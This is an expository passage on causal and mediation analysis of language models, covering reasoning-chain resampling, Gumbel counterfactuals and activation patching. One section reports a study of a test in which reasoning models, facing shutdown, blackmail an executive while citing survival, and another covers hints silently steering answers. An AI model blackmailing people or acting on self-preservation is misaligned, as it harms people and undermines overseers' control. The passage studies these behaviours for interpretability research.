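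For a language model, θ can be anything the writers of its training text knew but didn't write down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Suppose people who name a paper's author are right 95% of the time, while the model's guesses are right 10% of the time. After writing "Maxwell", a model that has learned its training text perfectly will continue as if there were a 95% chance that Maxwell is the author. This resembles the customer simulations, where the model inferred a customer's circumstances from a price an experimenter had chosen, except that here the model itself chose the name.

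### Training on the model's own choices

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. During training, the model predicts the expert's next action, then samples its own action, which goes into the context. The expert, who knows θ, reveals what they would have done, and the training penalty is −log of the probability the model gave to the expert's action. For observations, the model trains as usual on what actually happens. The actions in the context now come from the model, which has no access to θ, so they carry no information about θ and the model learns to infer nothing about it from them.

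This needs an expert who is available throughout training, because records of past games aren't enough. If the model picks box 2 and the record has box 1, the record doesn't show what would have happened next, and another record that starts with box 2 may come from a game with the prize elsewhere. Collecting more records doesn't help, because the same confounder affects them all. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem. Chatbots add another difficulty. Any token could come from the user or the model, so the network has to learn to treat each one both as evidence and as an intervention.

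Douglas and colleagues prove that a model that can act and see the results doesn't need an expert, because repeated retraining on its own actions removes the delusion. They also describe a related error in which the player's skill is the confounder. In a three-round game, a player picks a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Among random players, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. Two thirds of winners therefore started with a heart. A model that imitates winners will start with a heart two thirds of the time, although it would always complete the three diamonds if it started with one. Each time the model is retrained on its own games, its chance of starting with a diamond rises, from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then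 4/5.

Developers already train assistants on their own outputs, for example with human feedback, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that this reduces both errors. Their experiments used small networks and artificial games, so we don't know how much of either error remains in a commercial chatbot.

### Resampling a chain of reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is then a mediator between the question and the answer, although the question stays in the context and can also affect the answer directly.

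This mediator is easier to study than education or income. The software draws the next sentence at random given the text so far, and everything after that depends only on the text and new random draws, so nothing unmeasured can affect both the sentence and the answer. If we stop the model at some point and let it continue from there many times, we have a randomised experiment on what it writes next.

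In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used this resampling on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B. They chose ten hard maths problems that it solves 25–75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect attempt at each. The attempts averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they compared 100 continuations that kept it with 100 that started just before it, so the model could write something else.

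The *resampling importance* of a sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of final answers without it and with it. This comparison shows little if the model often writes nearly the same sentence again. *Counterfactual importance* therefore uses only the continuations in which the new sentence has a different meaning, as measured by a separate network that scores sentence similarity. The divergence gives the size of an effect but not its direction. For example, it is 0.38 when a sentence raises accuracy from 40% to 80%, and 0.33 when a sentence lowers accuracy from 80% to 40%.

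Earlier researchers had interrupted models and forced them to answer immediately. When Bogdan and colleagues did this, calculations had the largest effect. When they used resampling instead, sentences that make a plan or express doubt mattered more. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first gets 20, by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 and the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13 the model writes that it will convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching 19 rises sharply. Forcing an answer right after that sentence misses the effect, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

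The effect of sentence 13 is a total effect, which includes everything the sentence leads the model to write. Bogdan and colleagues also estimated direct effects between sentences by blocking the network's attention to one sentence and measuring the change in later ones. The two measures correlated weakly, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They should disagree somewhat, because total and direct effects differ and both estimates are noisy.

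### Ideas that return after deletion

Deleting a sentence once may not remove its idea. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports negative results from deleting or altering single steps and attributes them to redundancy, since a model can recover the right answer from the other steps. Even when a sentence matters, the model may restate it soon after the deletion, so both groups of continuations contain the idea and the estimated effect is close to zero.

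Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore remove an idea repeatedly until it stops coming back. They resample from the chosen sentence and find the most similar sentence in the new continuation. If it is similar enough, they resample again from that sentence. An idea's *resilience* is the number of rounds it keeps reappearing. They then recompute importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

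They applied this to a well-known test in which a company's AI system learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The researchers took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other type of sentence. Their importance was only about 0.001–0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, a divergence of 0.002 is a change of about three percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect.

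Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival don't drive the blackmail in these scenarios, but they don't claim that self-preservation plays no part. The emails about the shutdown remain in the prompt and could affect the decision even if the model writes nothing about survival.

The larger effect of planning sentences needs more caution, because the revised measure filters continuations by what happens later in them. Suppose 50 of 100 continuations end in blackmail with or without a planning sentence. If, after the sentence is deleted, 40 of those 50 restate the plan and none of the others do, the filter keeps 60 continuations, of which 10 end in blackmail. The rate appears to fall from 50% to 17%, although the sentence had no effect. The first comparison avoids this problem because it filters only on the replacement sentence, but it keeps continuations in which the idea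 returns later. In the blackmail test, every type of sentence had fairly similar importance by this measure.

### Hand-written edits

A researcher can also insert a new sentence into the reasoning. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. They wrote some themselves and took others from different models or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they let the model continue from the same point many times and picked the continuations that began with a sentence of the intended kind.

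The inserted sentences had small and unstable effects on the blackmail rate. The resampled ones had much larger effects, reducing the rate by up to 100% in some cases. The immediate reactions differed less, and in maths problems the pattern changed:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Maths: ignored | Maths: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
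| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

Macar and colleagues argue that models often ignore or correct text they would not have written. Another possible reason is that resampled sentences are more specific. "However, that's speculative" responds to a particular idea in the preceding sentence, while "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could follow almost any sentence. The two edits would then differ in content as well as origin.

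Some hand-written edits have large effects. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inserted a sentence asserting that the agent's second choice of move was correct, then forced the agent to act. The agent switched in every case where it had given its eventual action a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. The inserted sentence named a specific action, and the agent had no chance to reconsider. A weak effect in the blackmail test therefore doesn't mean that inserted text has weak effects in general.

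### Reasoning written under a hint

A model's answer can also depend on something its reasoning never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They found 40 questions where the hint made the model choose that answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the beginning of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish it 100 times.

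The more of the reasoning they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, also appeared 30% less often in reasoning written under a hint.

Pasting combines the mediator from one condition with the question from the other, as the definition of a natural indirect effect requires. But the researchers chose reasoning that had already reached the hinted answer, which probably makes the effect look larger than it is on average. To estimate the average effect, they would have to paste in a random sample of all the reasoning the model wrote under the hint.

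In a second experiment, a model decided whether to interview candidates with identical résumés but names suggesting different ethnicities and genders. A regression attributed 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men to which sentences appeared in the model's reasoning. That share could be too high, because some sentences only state a decision that has already been made. Macar and colleagues note that "Therefore, the answer is no" appears with a "no" answer 99% of the time but has almost no effect on it, because the earlier text has already determined the answer.

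### Judged and measured importance

People who read a model's reasoning often try to pick out the steps that mattered, and developers use language models to do this at scale. In September 2026, Du, Hoyle and colleagues, in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), compared such judgments with resampling. They measured the *advantage* of a step, which is

P(same final answer | text including the step) − P(same final answer | text before the step).

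Unlike a divergence, the advantage can be positive or negative. In one response to a geometry problem, a sentence about rechecking the problem setup had an advantage of zero, while a similar sentence about the coordinates of a point raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

The main dataset has 180 maths problems and ten responses to each from three small Qwen3 models. Du and colleagues generated 50 continuations from every step and called a step consequential if it produced a lasting change of more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps in the main test met this standard. They asked language models to read the text and rank the steps by how likely they were to be consequential. They scored the rankings on a scale where the maximum is 1 and random guessing gets about 0.02. Because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect judge would score only about 0.5–0.6.

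The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of that ceiling. Judges trained on measured advantages reached 0.28–0.30 for responses with wrong answers but only 0.065–0.10 for responses with right ones. Responses with wrong answers may be easier to judge partly because the model often goes wrong in the sentence that states the answer, and that sentence is easy to find. Du and colleagues tested only models as judges, so people might do better or worse.

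A step can be necessary and still have almost no advantage. Suppose a model writes a certain calculation 98% of the time, and its answer is always right with the calculation but right only 20% of the time without it. Before the step, the chance of a right answer is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 98.4%. Writing the calculation raises that to 100%, so its advantage is only 1.6 percentage points, although the chance of a right answer is 80 points lower without it. Counterfactual importance is meant to measure that larger difference, but only about two of 100 continuations would omit the calculation, so the estimate would be very noisy.

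For the same reason, Du and colleagues go too far in one of their conclusions. When the smallest model used its longer "thinking" mode, the share of responses with a good chance of success from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that these problems were effectively solved before the response began. But that chance comes from continuations that include all the remaining reasoning, so a model that needs fifty steps and always gets them right would have a 100% chance from the start.

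Leaving out later steps is a better test of whether they are necessary. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models usually reach a point after which further reasoning no longer changes the probability of the answer. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance.

Du and colleagues also tested hints, using questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. At least one step was consequential in 58% of responses without a hint, but in only 15% with a hint in the prompt, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. While the hint is in the prompt, it can determine the answer whatever the model writes, in which case no single step makes a difference. The transplanted reasoning changed answers gradually because the hint was gone, and only the pasted reasoning could still carry its influence.

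### An influential sentence may not describe the computation

Resampling shows that a sentence changes the answer, but not that the sentence accurately describes how the network reaches it. In the résumé experiment, a reminder that the question was whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a "yes" by up to 7.5 percentage points. For another résumé, a sentence noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points. The reminder gives no reason to interview anyone, and being bilingual sounds like a point in the candidate's favour, so neither sentence explains the decision.

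Suppose the sentence "I'll check this by substitution" raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 80%. The sentence may help because the model then carries out the substitution and catches an error. But it could also help because it tends to precede long, careful solutions in the training text, even if the check itself is useless. We could test whether the check matters by replacing it with an equally long passage that checks nothing. Even if it does matter, the network might be using the result in a way the text doesn't describe.

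A sentence may also accurately describe a calculation inside the network but have no effect on the answer, because the network would have given the same answer without it. Resampling would give that sentence zero importance. To find out whether a description is accurate, we need evidence about the activations as well as the text.

### What this same sentence would have been

Resampling gives the distribution of texts a model would write after some change, but not how one particular text would have differed. For example, if a model wrote "I visited the Louvre in Paris", resampling can't show what an edited version of the model would have written on that same occasion. That question belongs to the level of imagining, and answering it requires a structural model of the sampling itself.

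Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, treat each token as the winner of a contest. Every possible token w gets the score

log p(w | text so far) + U(w),

and the highest score wins. The noise U(w) comes from the Gumbel distribution, which one can sample by taking a uniform random number r between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log r). With this noise, each token wins with exactly the probability the model gives it. All the randomness is now in U, so we can keep U fixed while changing the model.

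For an existing sentence we don't know the noise, but we can sample noise that would have produced it:

1. At each position, draw a winning score for the token that actually appears. Its distribution is the standard Gumbel.
2. Draw a score for every other token from a Gumbel distribution centred on its log probability, allowing only values below the winning score.
3. Subtract each token's log probability from its score to get its noise.
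4. Generate a new sentence with the changed model and the same noise, using fresh noise if it runs longer than the original.

If the model hasn't changed, the procedure always returns the original sentence, so any difference comes from the edit. Many sets of noise could have produced the same sentence, so repeating the procedure can give different counterfactuals.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects. They edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome and, separately, to make New Zealand the home of koalas. They also steered the activations of GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, and compared LLaMA3-8b with its instruction-tuned version. For each change, the original model continued the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, which were usually unrelated to the edit. An edit without side effects would have left nearly all of these continuations unchanged.

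The Louvre and koala edits changed the text less than the other methods did, by about 10–15% on a measure of how many insertions, deletions and substitutions separate two strings. Side effects tend to spread because the model conditions on the words it has already generated. The paper prints five random examples for each of these two factual edits. In each set, four continuations are identical to the original, and the fifth diverges at one word and stays different from there on.

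They also took 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. In the counterfactual versions, 54.6% mentioned Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Other details changed too. One original sentence said that Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in 1308, and its counterfactual said that Pope Hadrian established it in 1108.

These figures depend on the choice of noise. Suppose the original model gives Paris 50%, London 25% and Rome 25%, and the edited model gives them 25%, 25% and 50%. The original model wrote "Paris". Four noise models reproduce both distributions exactly but disagree about what the edited model would have written:

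| Noise model | Paris | London | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| One random number, cities in the order Paris, London, Rome | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| One random number, cities in the order London, Paris, Rome | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Separate noise for each model | 25% | 25% | 50% |

In the middle two rows, the software divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per city and picks the city whose segment contains the random number. The answer then depends on the order in which the cities are listed, which is arbitrary. The calculation in the last row ignores the original sentence.

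In this example, Gumbel noise keeps the original word 50% of the time, while fresh sampling from the edited model would produce it 25% of the time. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that Gumbel noise always makes the original token more likely. The 45.4% of sentences that kept Paris therefore don't measure how often the edited model would name Paris in new text. The choice of noise also matters for agents. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) uses Gumbel noise to estimate what an agent would have done and reported if the user had worded a request differently.

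One reason Ravfogel and colleagues give for choosing Gumbel noise is that it is *counterfactually stable*, which means that a word can be replaced only by one whose probability has grown by a larger factor. This rules out the last row of the table, because separate noise could turn an original "Rome" into "Paris" even though the edit made Rome more likely. But both middle rows are stable in this example, and stability allows any share for Rome between 0% and 50%. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that, with more than two options, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities if each option's score is a fixed value plus independent noise from a common distribution. This proof settles which noise to use only for someone who accepts that form for the scores, which comes from a 1927 theory of human choice.

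*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* objects that Gumbel noise goes beyond stability without a clear reason, and gives an example where it favours one outcome over another with no support from the observation. If the software saved its random seed, we can get a definite answer for that run by loading the edited model and running the same sampling code with that seed. For a sentence found on the web, further sampling from either model can't tell us which noise to assume.

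## Measuring mediation inside the network

Resampling can show that a sentence changes a model's answer, but the sentence is only the part of the computation that appears as text. Between the prompt and each new token, the network computes a long series of activations. Any of these can be the mediator, with the prompt as the cause and the probability of some continuation as the outcome.

A network closely fits the definition of a structural causal model, because each activation is a known function of earlier ones, with no noise or unrecorded variables. Deciding what counts as one variable is harder. As Mueller and colleagues explain, a researcher can easily find and set a single neuron (one number in a layer's output), but a neuron often doesn't match any concept a person would recognise. A weighted combination of neurons may match better, but finding it usually requires training an additional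 model. Whole layers and attention heads are coarser choices. A researcher can also treat several neurons as one mediator, but n neurons form 2ⁿ possible groups, which is too many to test.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Mediation analysis of language models became popular with Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They gave GPT-2 a sentence about a nurse, replaced "nurse" with "man", and compared the probabilities of the next word:

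| Prompt | "he" | "she" | Ratio of "he" to "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find a neuron's direct effect, they ran the "man" prompt but held the neuron at its value from the "nurse" prompt. To find its indirect effect, they ran the "nurse" prompt and set only that neuron to its value from the "man" prompt. If that raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, for example, the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.5.

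Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and only 0.12 in the same network with random weights, so nearly all of the effect came from training. Not all of it is bias, because a model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" should still prefer "he" after "man". If its ratio of "he" to "she" after "man" were the same 13.1, its total effect would be about 12.

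Vig and colleagues matched the effect of setting all the neurons by setting only 4% of them. More than half of that 4% were in the word embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) or the first layer. The neurons' separate effects added up to only 4.0, while setting them all together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another. Some of this gap could come from measuring effects as ratios. If 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 4.7% independently, their separate effects would add up to 4.7, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 99. However, Vig and colleagues report that their results are robust to other measures.

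"Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis" also studied attention heads, using longer prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". It compared the probabilities of the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming", then changed "she" to "he". In GPT-2 small, setting ten of the 144 heads to the values they take with "he" matched the effect of setting all of them. The first six heads that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect. Unlike in the training-course example, the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, so there seemed to be little interaction.

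The total effect was also much smaller here. It was about 0.12 over all the prompts, and about 0.25 after excluding those where the effect had the unexpected sign and then the weakest quarter of the rest.

### Clean, corrupted and restored runs

Causal tracing applies the same idea to facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it to find where a model processes the subject of a prompt such as "The capital of Italy is". It takes three runs:

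1. **Clean run.** The model reads the normal prompt, and the researcher records every activation and the probability of the right answer.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "Italy", which usually makes the right answer less likely.
3. **Restored run.** The model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher puts back one activation from the clean run and lets the network compute the rest.

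The indirect effect of the activation is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run, and its probability recovered to an average of 19.5% when they restored the most influential activation at the last token of the subject.

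In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) traced the same kind of facts in SpiritLM, a model that accepts both text and speech. They turned the prompts into synthetic speech and located the subject in each recording. With text, the effects were strong around the subject's tokens, much as in the text-only model SpiritLM is based on. With speech, they were far weaker and more spread out, though still visible around the subject. Modica and colleagues can't tell whether the model recalls facts differently from speech or whether the method works less well on speech. Automatic transcription of the recordings got 19% of the words wrong, which suggests that some of the names may have been hard to recognise.

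A smaller indirect effect can also simply mean that the model was less sure of the answer to begin with. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) therefore uses the percentage recovered,

100 × (P restored − P corrupted) / (P clean − P corrupted),

and compares models only on prompts with similar clean probabilities. Suppose the clean, corrupted and restored probabilities are 60%, 10% and 40% for text, and 30%, 5% and 20% for speech. The indirect effect is 30 points for text and 15 for speech, but the activation recovers 60% of the lost probability in both.

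### What a patch can identify

Natural effects depend on a case that combines one treatment with the mediator value from another, which nobody can observe in people. In a network, we can create that case by running one prompt with an activation copied from another. Because we set the activation and control the rest of the run, no hidden common cause can distort the result. As Vig and colleagues point out, we can also observe the same sentence under any intervention. Once we specify the prompts, component, replacement value and outcome, the effect of the patch is a fixed number that anyone with the weights can calculate. We need a representative sample only to estimate the average effect over other prompts.

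*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that although this number is identified, a large effect does not identify a component as the mechanism's location. Its example is a small system in which two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0. "Removing" a component from the clean run means giving it its corrupted value, and "restoring" it in the corrupted run means giving it its clean value.

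| Run | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, A removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, B removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, A restored | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, B restored | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing either component alone leaves the output unchanged, while restoring either one alone recovers it in full. Every row is correct, but a researcher who only removed components would conclude that neither matters, and one who restored only A might conclude that A is the mechanism.

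The pattern reverses if the output needs both components. Removing either one then destroys the output, and restoring either one alone has no effect (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). A search that tests components one at a time can therefore find only one of the two. In an example from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the search restores A first. The output doesn't change, so the search marks A as irrelevant and leaves it restored. Restoring B then brings back the output, so the search reports only B.

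Researchers often look for a *circuit*, a set of components that reproduces the behaviour when they disable everything else. In the system where either component is enough, A alone, B alone, and A and B together all qualify. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and no general rule can choose between them because they are interchangeable. We can rule out the explanation that includes only B by setting A to 1 while the input is 0. The output is then 1, but that explanation predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the explanation that includes only A. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

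### Interaction between components

The gap between removing and restoring is an interaction, like the one between the course and the certificate in the training-course example. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that for any component of a transformer,

removal effect = restoration effect + interaction.

With A and B, this is 0 = 1 + (−1). Naming conventions also differ. If the corrupted prompt is the baseline, Pearl's natural indirect effect is the restoration effect, but Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues use the name for the removal effect. Two papers can therefore correctly report different "indirect effects" for the same head.

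The interaction depends on how far the two prompts move the component, how far they move the rest of the network, and how the later layers combine the two. If the output were the product of the component M and everything else B, the interaction would be the change in M times the change in B, while if the output were their sum, the interaction would be zero. This helps explain why Vig and colleagues found little interaction among attention heads, since their prompts differed only in whether they used "she" or "he".

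The gap between a head's restoration and removal effects can be large when the prompts differ more. In a much-studied task, GPT-2 small must complete a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with the right name, "Anna". The outcome is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues paired 1,000 such prompts with corrupted versions in which no name appears twice. One head that copies the right name to the output had a restoration effect of 2.58, the largest of all 144 heads, but a removal effect of only 0.29, the twelfth largest.

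Nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 by removal effect, but only one ranked that high by restoration effect. Their contribution depends on other heads that are active at the same time, so restoring one of them alone does little.

Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. It was 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural.

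Interactions also occur between groups of heads. Removing the 26 heads of the published circuit for the name task lowered the outcome by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit has been removed.

The basic remedy is to patch in both directions and report the difference. A large difference suggests that the component's importance depends on what the rest of the network is doing. To find out which other components are involved, researchers have to patch pairs and larger groups. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is manageable, but larger groups soon become too numerous to search.

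### Self-repair

A removal effect can also be small because another component takes over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they knocked out one attention layer in Chinchilla 7B, another increased its effect to compensate. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout therefore can't explain the compensation in this model, although it had earlier been suggested as the reason networks learn to compensate.

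In self-repair, removing one component changes how others behave. In the name task, one backup head has a removal effect of 0.05 in the intact network and 0.31 after the researchers remove the heads that normally copy the name. Another backup head's effect goes from −0.36 to +0.24, so it hurts performance until those heads are removed. In the example with A and B, by contrast, both components are active all along.

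To block self-repair, we can remove a component and hold some later components at their values from the original run. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, published such a method in October 2026. They explain it with a standard puzzle in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it anyway, so removing Suzy's throw changes nothing. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, Suzy's throw makes the difference. They call the components they hold fixed "witnesses", and they average over many choices of witnesses because they rarely know which ones matter. This reversed the order of the two groups in the name task:

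| Removal effect | Heads that normally copy the name | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Averaged over witnesses | 1.16 | 0.60 |

Their search program, JuntaLearner, looks for sets of heads instead of testing each head separately. Every head has a score. The program adds random noise to the scores, removes the highest-scoring heads together, and measures how much worse the model does on the task. It then raises the scores of heads in sets whose removal hurts performance. The sets start large, to catch effects that appear only when several heads are missing, and then shrink.

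Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested the program on three models and five tasks. These are average scores that favour small circuits and have a maximum of 1:

| Method | Performance lost without the circuit | Performance kept with only the circuit | Loss on the task minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings chosen for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
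| Removing one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

With one setting per model, the program is hardly better than the simple method. The advantage in the first row is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose the settings using the same scores. The program is faster on Llama-3.1-8B, taking about 15 minutes on the slowest task compared with 97 for the simple method, but slower on the two smaller models.

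Most of the evidence favours removing heads in sets, and less of it favours holding witnesses fixed. Holding all eligible witnesses fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama and improved only the last column's scores on Qwen3, possibly because it also blocks normal pathways. If an early head works entirely through later ones, holding all the later ones fixed makes the early head look useless.

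### Activations the model never produces

Another problem is the choice of replacement value. Some researchers set an activation to zero, and others use its average over many prompts. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the objection that both can take the network too far from states it could reach. If a neuron is always near −3 or +3, for example, its average may be zero, a value it never has. Causal tracing has a similar problem, since adding noise to the embedding of "Italy" usually produces an embedding that doesn't correspond to any word.

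Setting a neuron to a value it never has in normal runs can activate pathways that are otherwise inactive and change the output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls these hidden pathways. Suppose a neuron's value is always between 4 and 6 in normal runs, and a later unit switches on only if that value falls below 1. Setting the neuron to zero switches on the later unit and may change the answer completely. The effect is real in the altered network, but it doesn't show how the network normally answers.

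An effect is suspect if it appears when a component's activation is replaced with zeros or noise but vanishes when the replacement comes from a real prompt. Researchers usually address this by taking every replacement from another real prompt. The component then has a possible value, but the combination of that value with the rest of the network's activations may still be one that never occurs. Researchers can check for this by comparing the patched activations, and those in later layers, with activations from ordinary runs.

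### Topic differences between prompts

Confounding can return when researchers compare different prompts instead of editing one. In an invented example, a neuron is active for 90% of prompts about politics and 10% of prompts about cooking. The model gives toxic answers to 10% of the political prompts and 2% of the cooking prompts, whether or not the neuron is active. With equal numbers of political and cooking prompts, the toxicity rate is 9.2% when the neuron is active and 2.8% when it isn't. The neuron appears to cause toxicity, but its activity only reflects the topic. Researchers can detect this by checking harmless prompts on the same topic, which activate the neuron just as often.

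The remedy is back-door adjustment or weighting. If we weight the prompts so that both topics count equally whether the neuron is active or not, the rate is 6% in both cases. In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) applied weighting to two small models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini. They sorted prompts into three topics and estimated how much of the toxicity ran through each layer's feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. After they adjusted for topic, the effects were more evenly spread across the blocks, especially in Bloomz.

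These experiments are preliminary. Three topics are a crude division, and their toxicity rates differed by only about one or two percentage points. Fotouhi and colleagues also estimated the effects from ordinary runs instead of patching, which makes positivity a problem, because a prompt determines the activations and so never occurs with those of another prompt. They reduced this problem by compressing both to 25 numbers, which discards some information. They had not yet tested whether disabling the blocks they identified would reduce toxicity.

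Patching doesn't require positivity, but the two prompts should be about the same topic. Otherwise, the copied activation may carry information about the topic as well as toxicity.

### Many explanations for one network

Even if every patch is sound, several explanations may fit all the results. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

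Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions:

- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, such as AND or OR, that would match its activations. The average circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, or 45,543 in total.
- **Algorithm first.** They started with two possible algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A match had to survive interventions, which means that changing a step in the algorithm and the corresponding neurons in the network always gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

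They then trained many networks on various simple logical functions. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

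The largest counts overstate the number of fundamentally different theories, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by one neuron, and the same algorithm in a different set of neurons counts as another explanation. But the first network alone matched two different algorithms perfectly, and Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

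It is less clear how far these results apply to language models, which are much larger but also perform many more tasks. In one somewhat larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Explanations as estimates

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using standard statistical methods, they found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because they had deliberately not corrected for testing many locations at once. The paper argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate.

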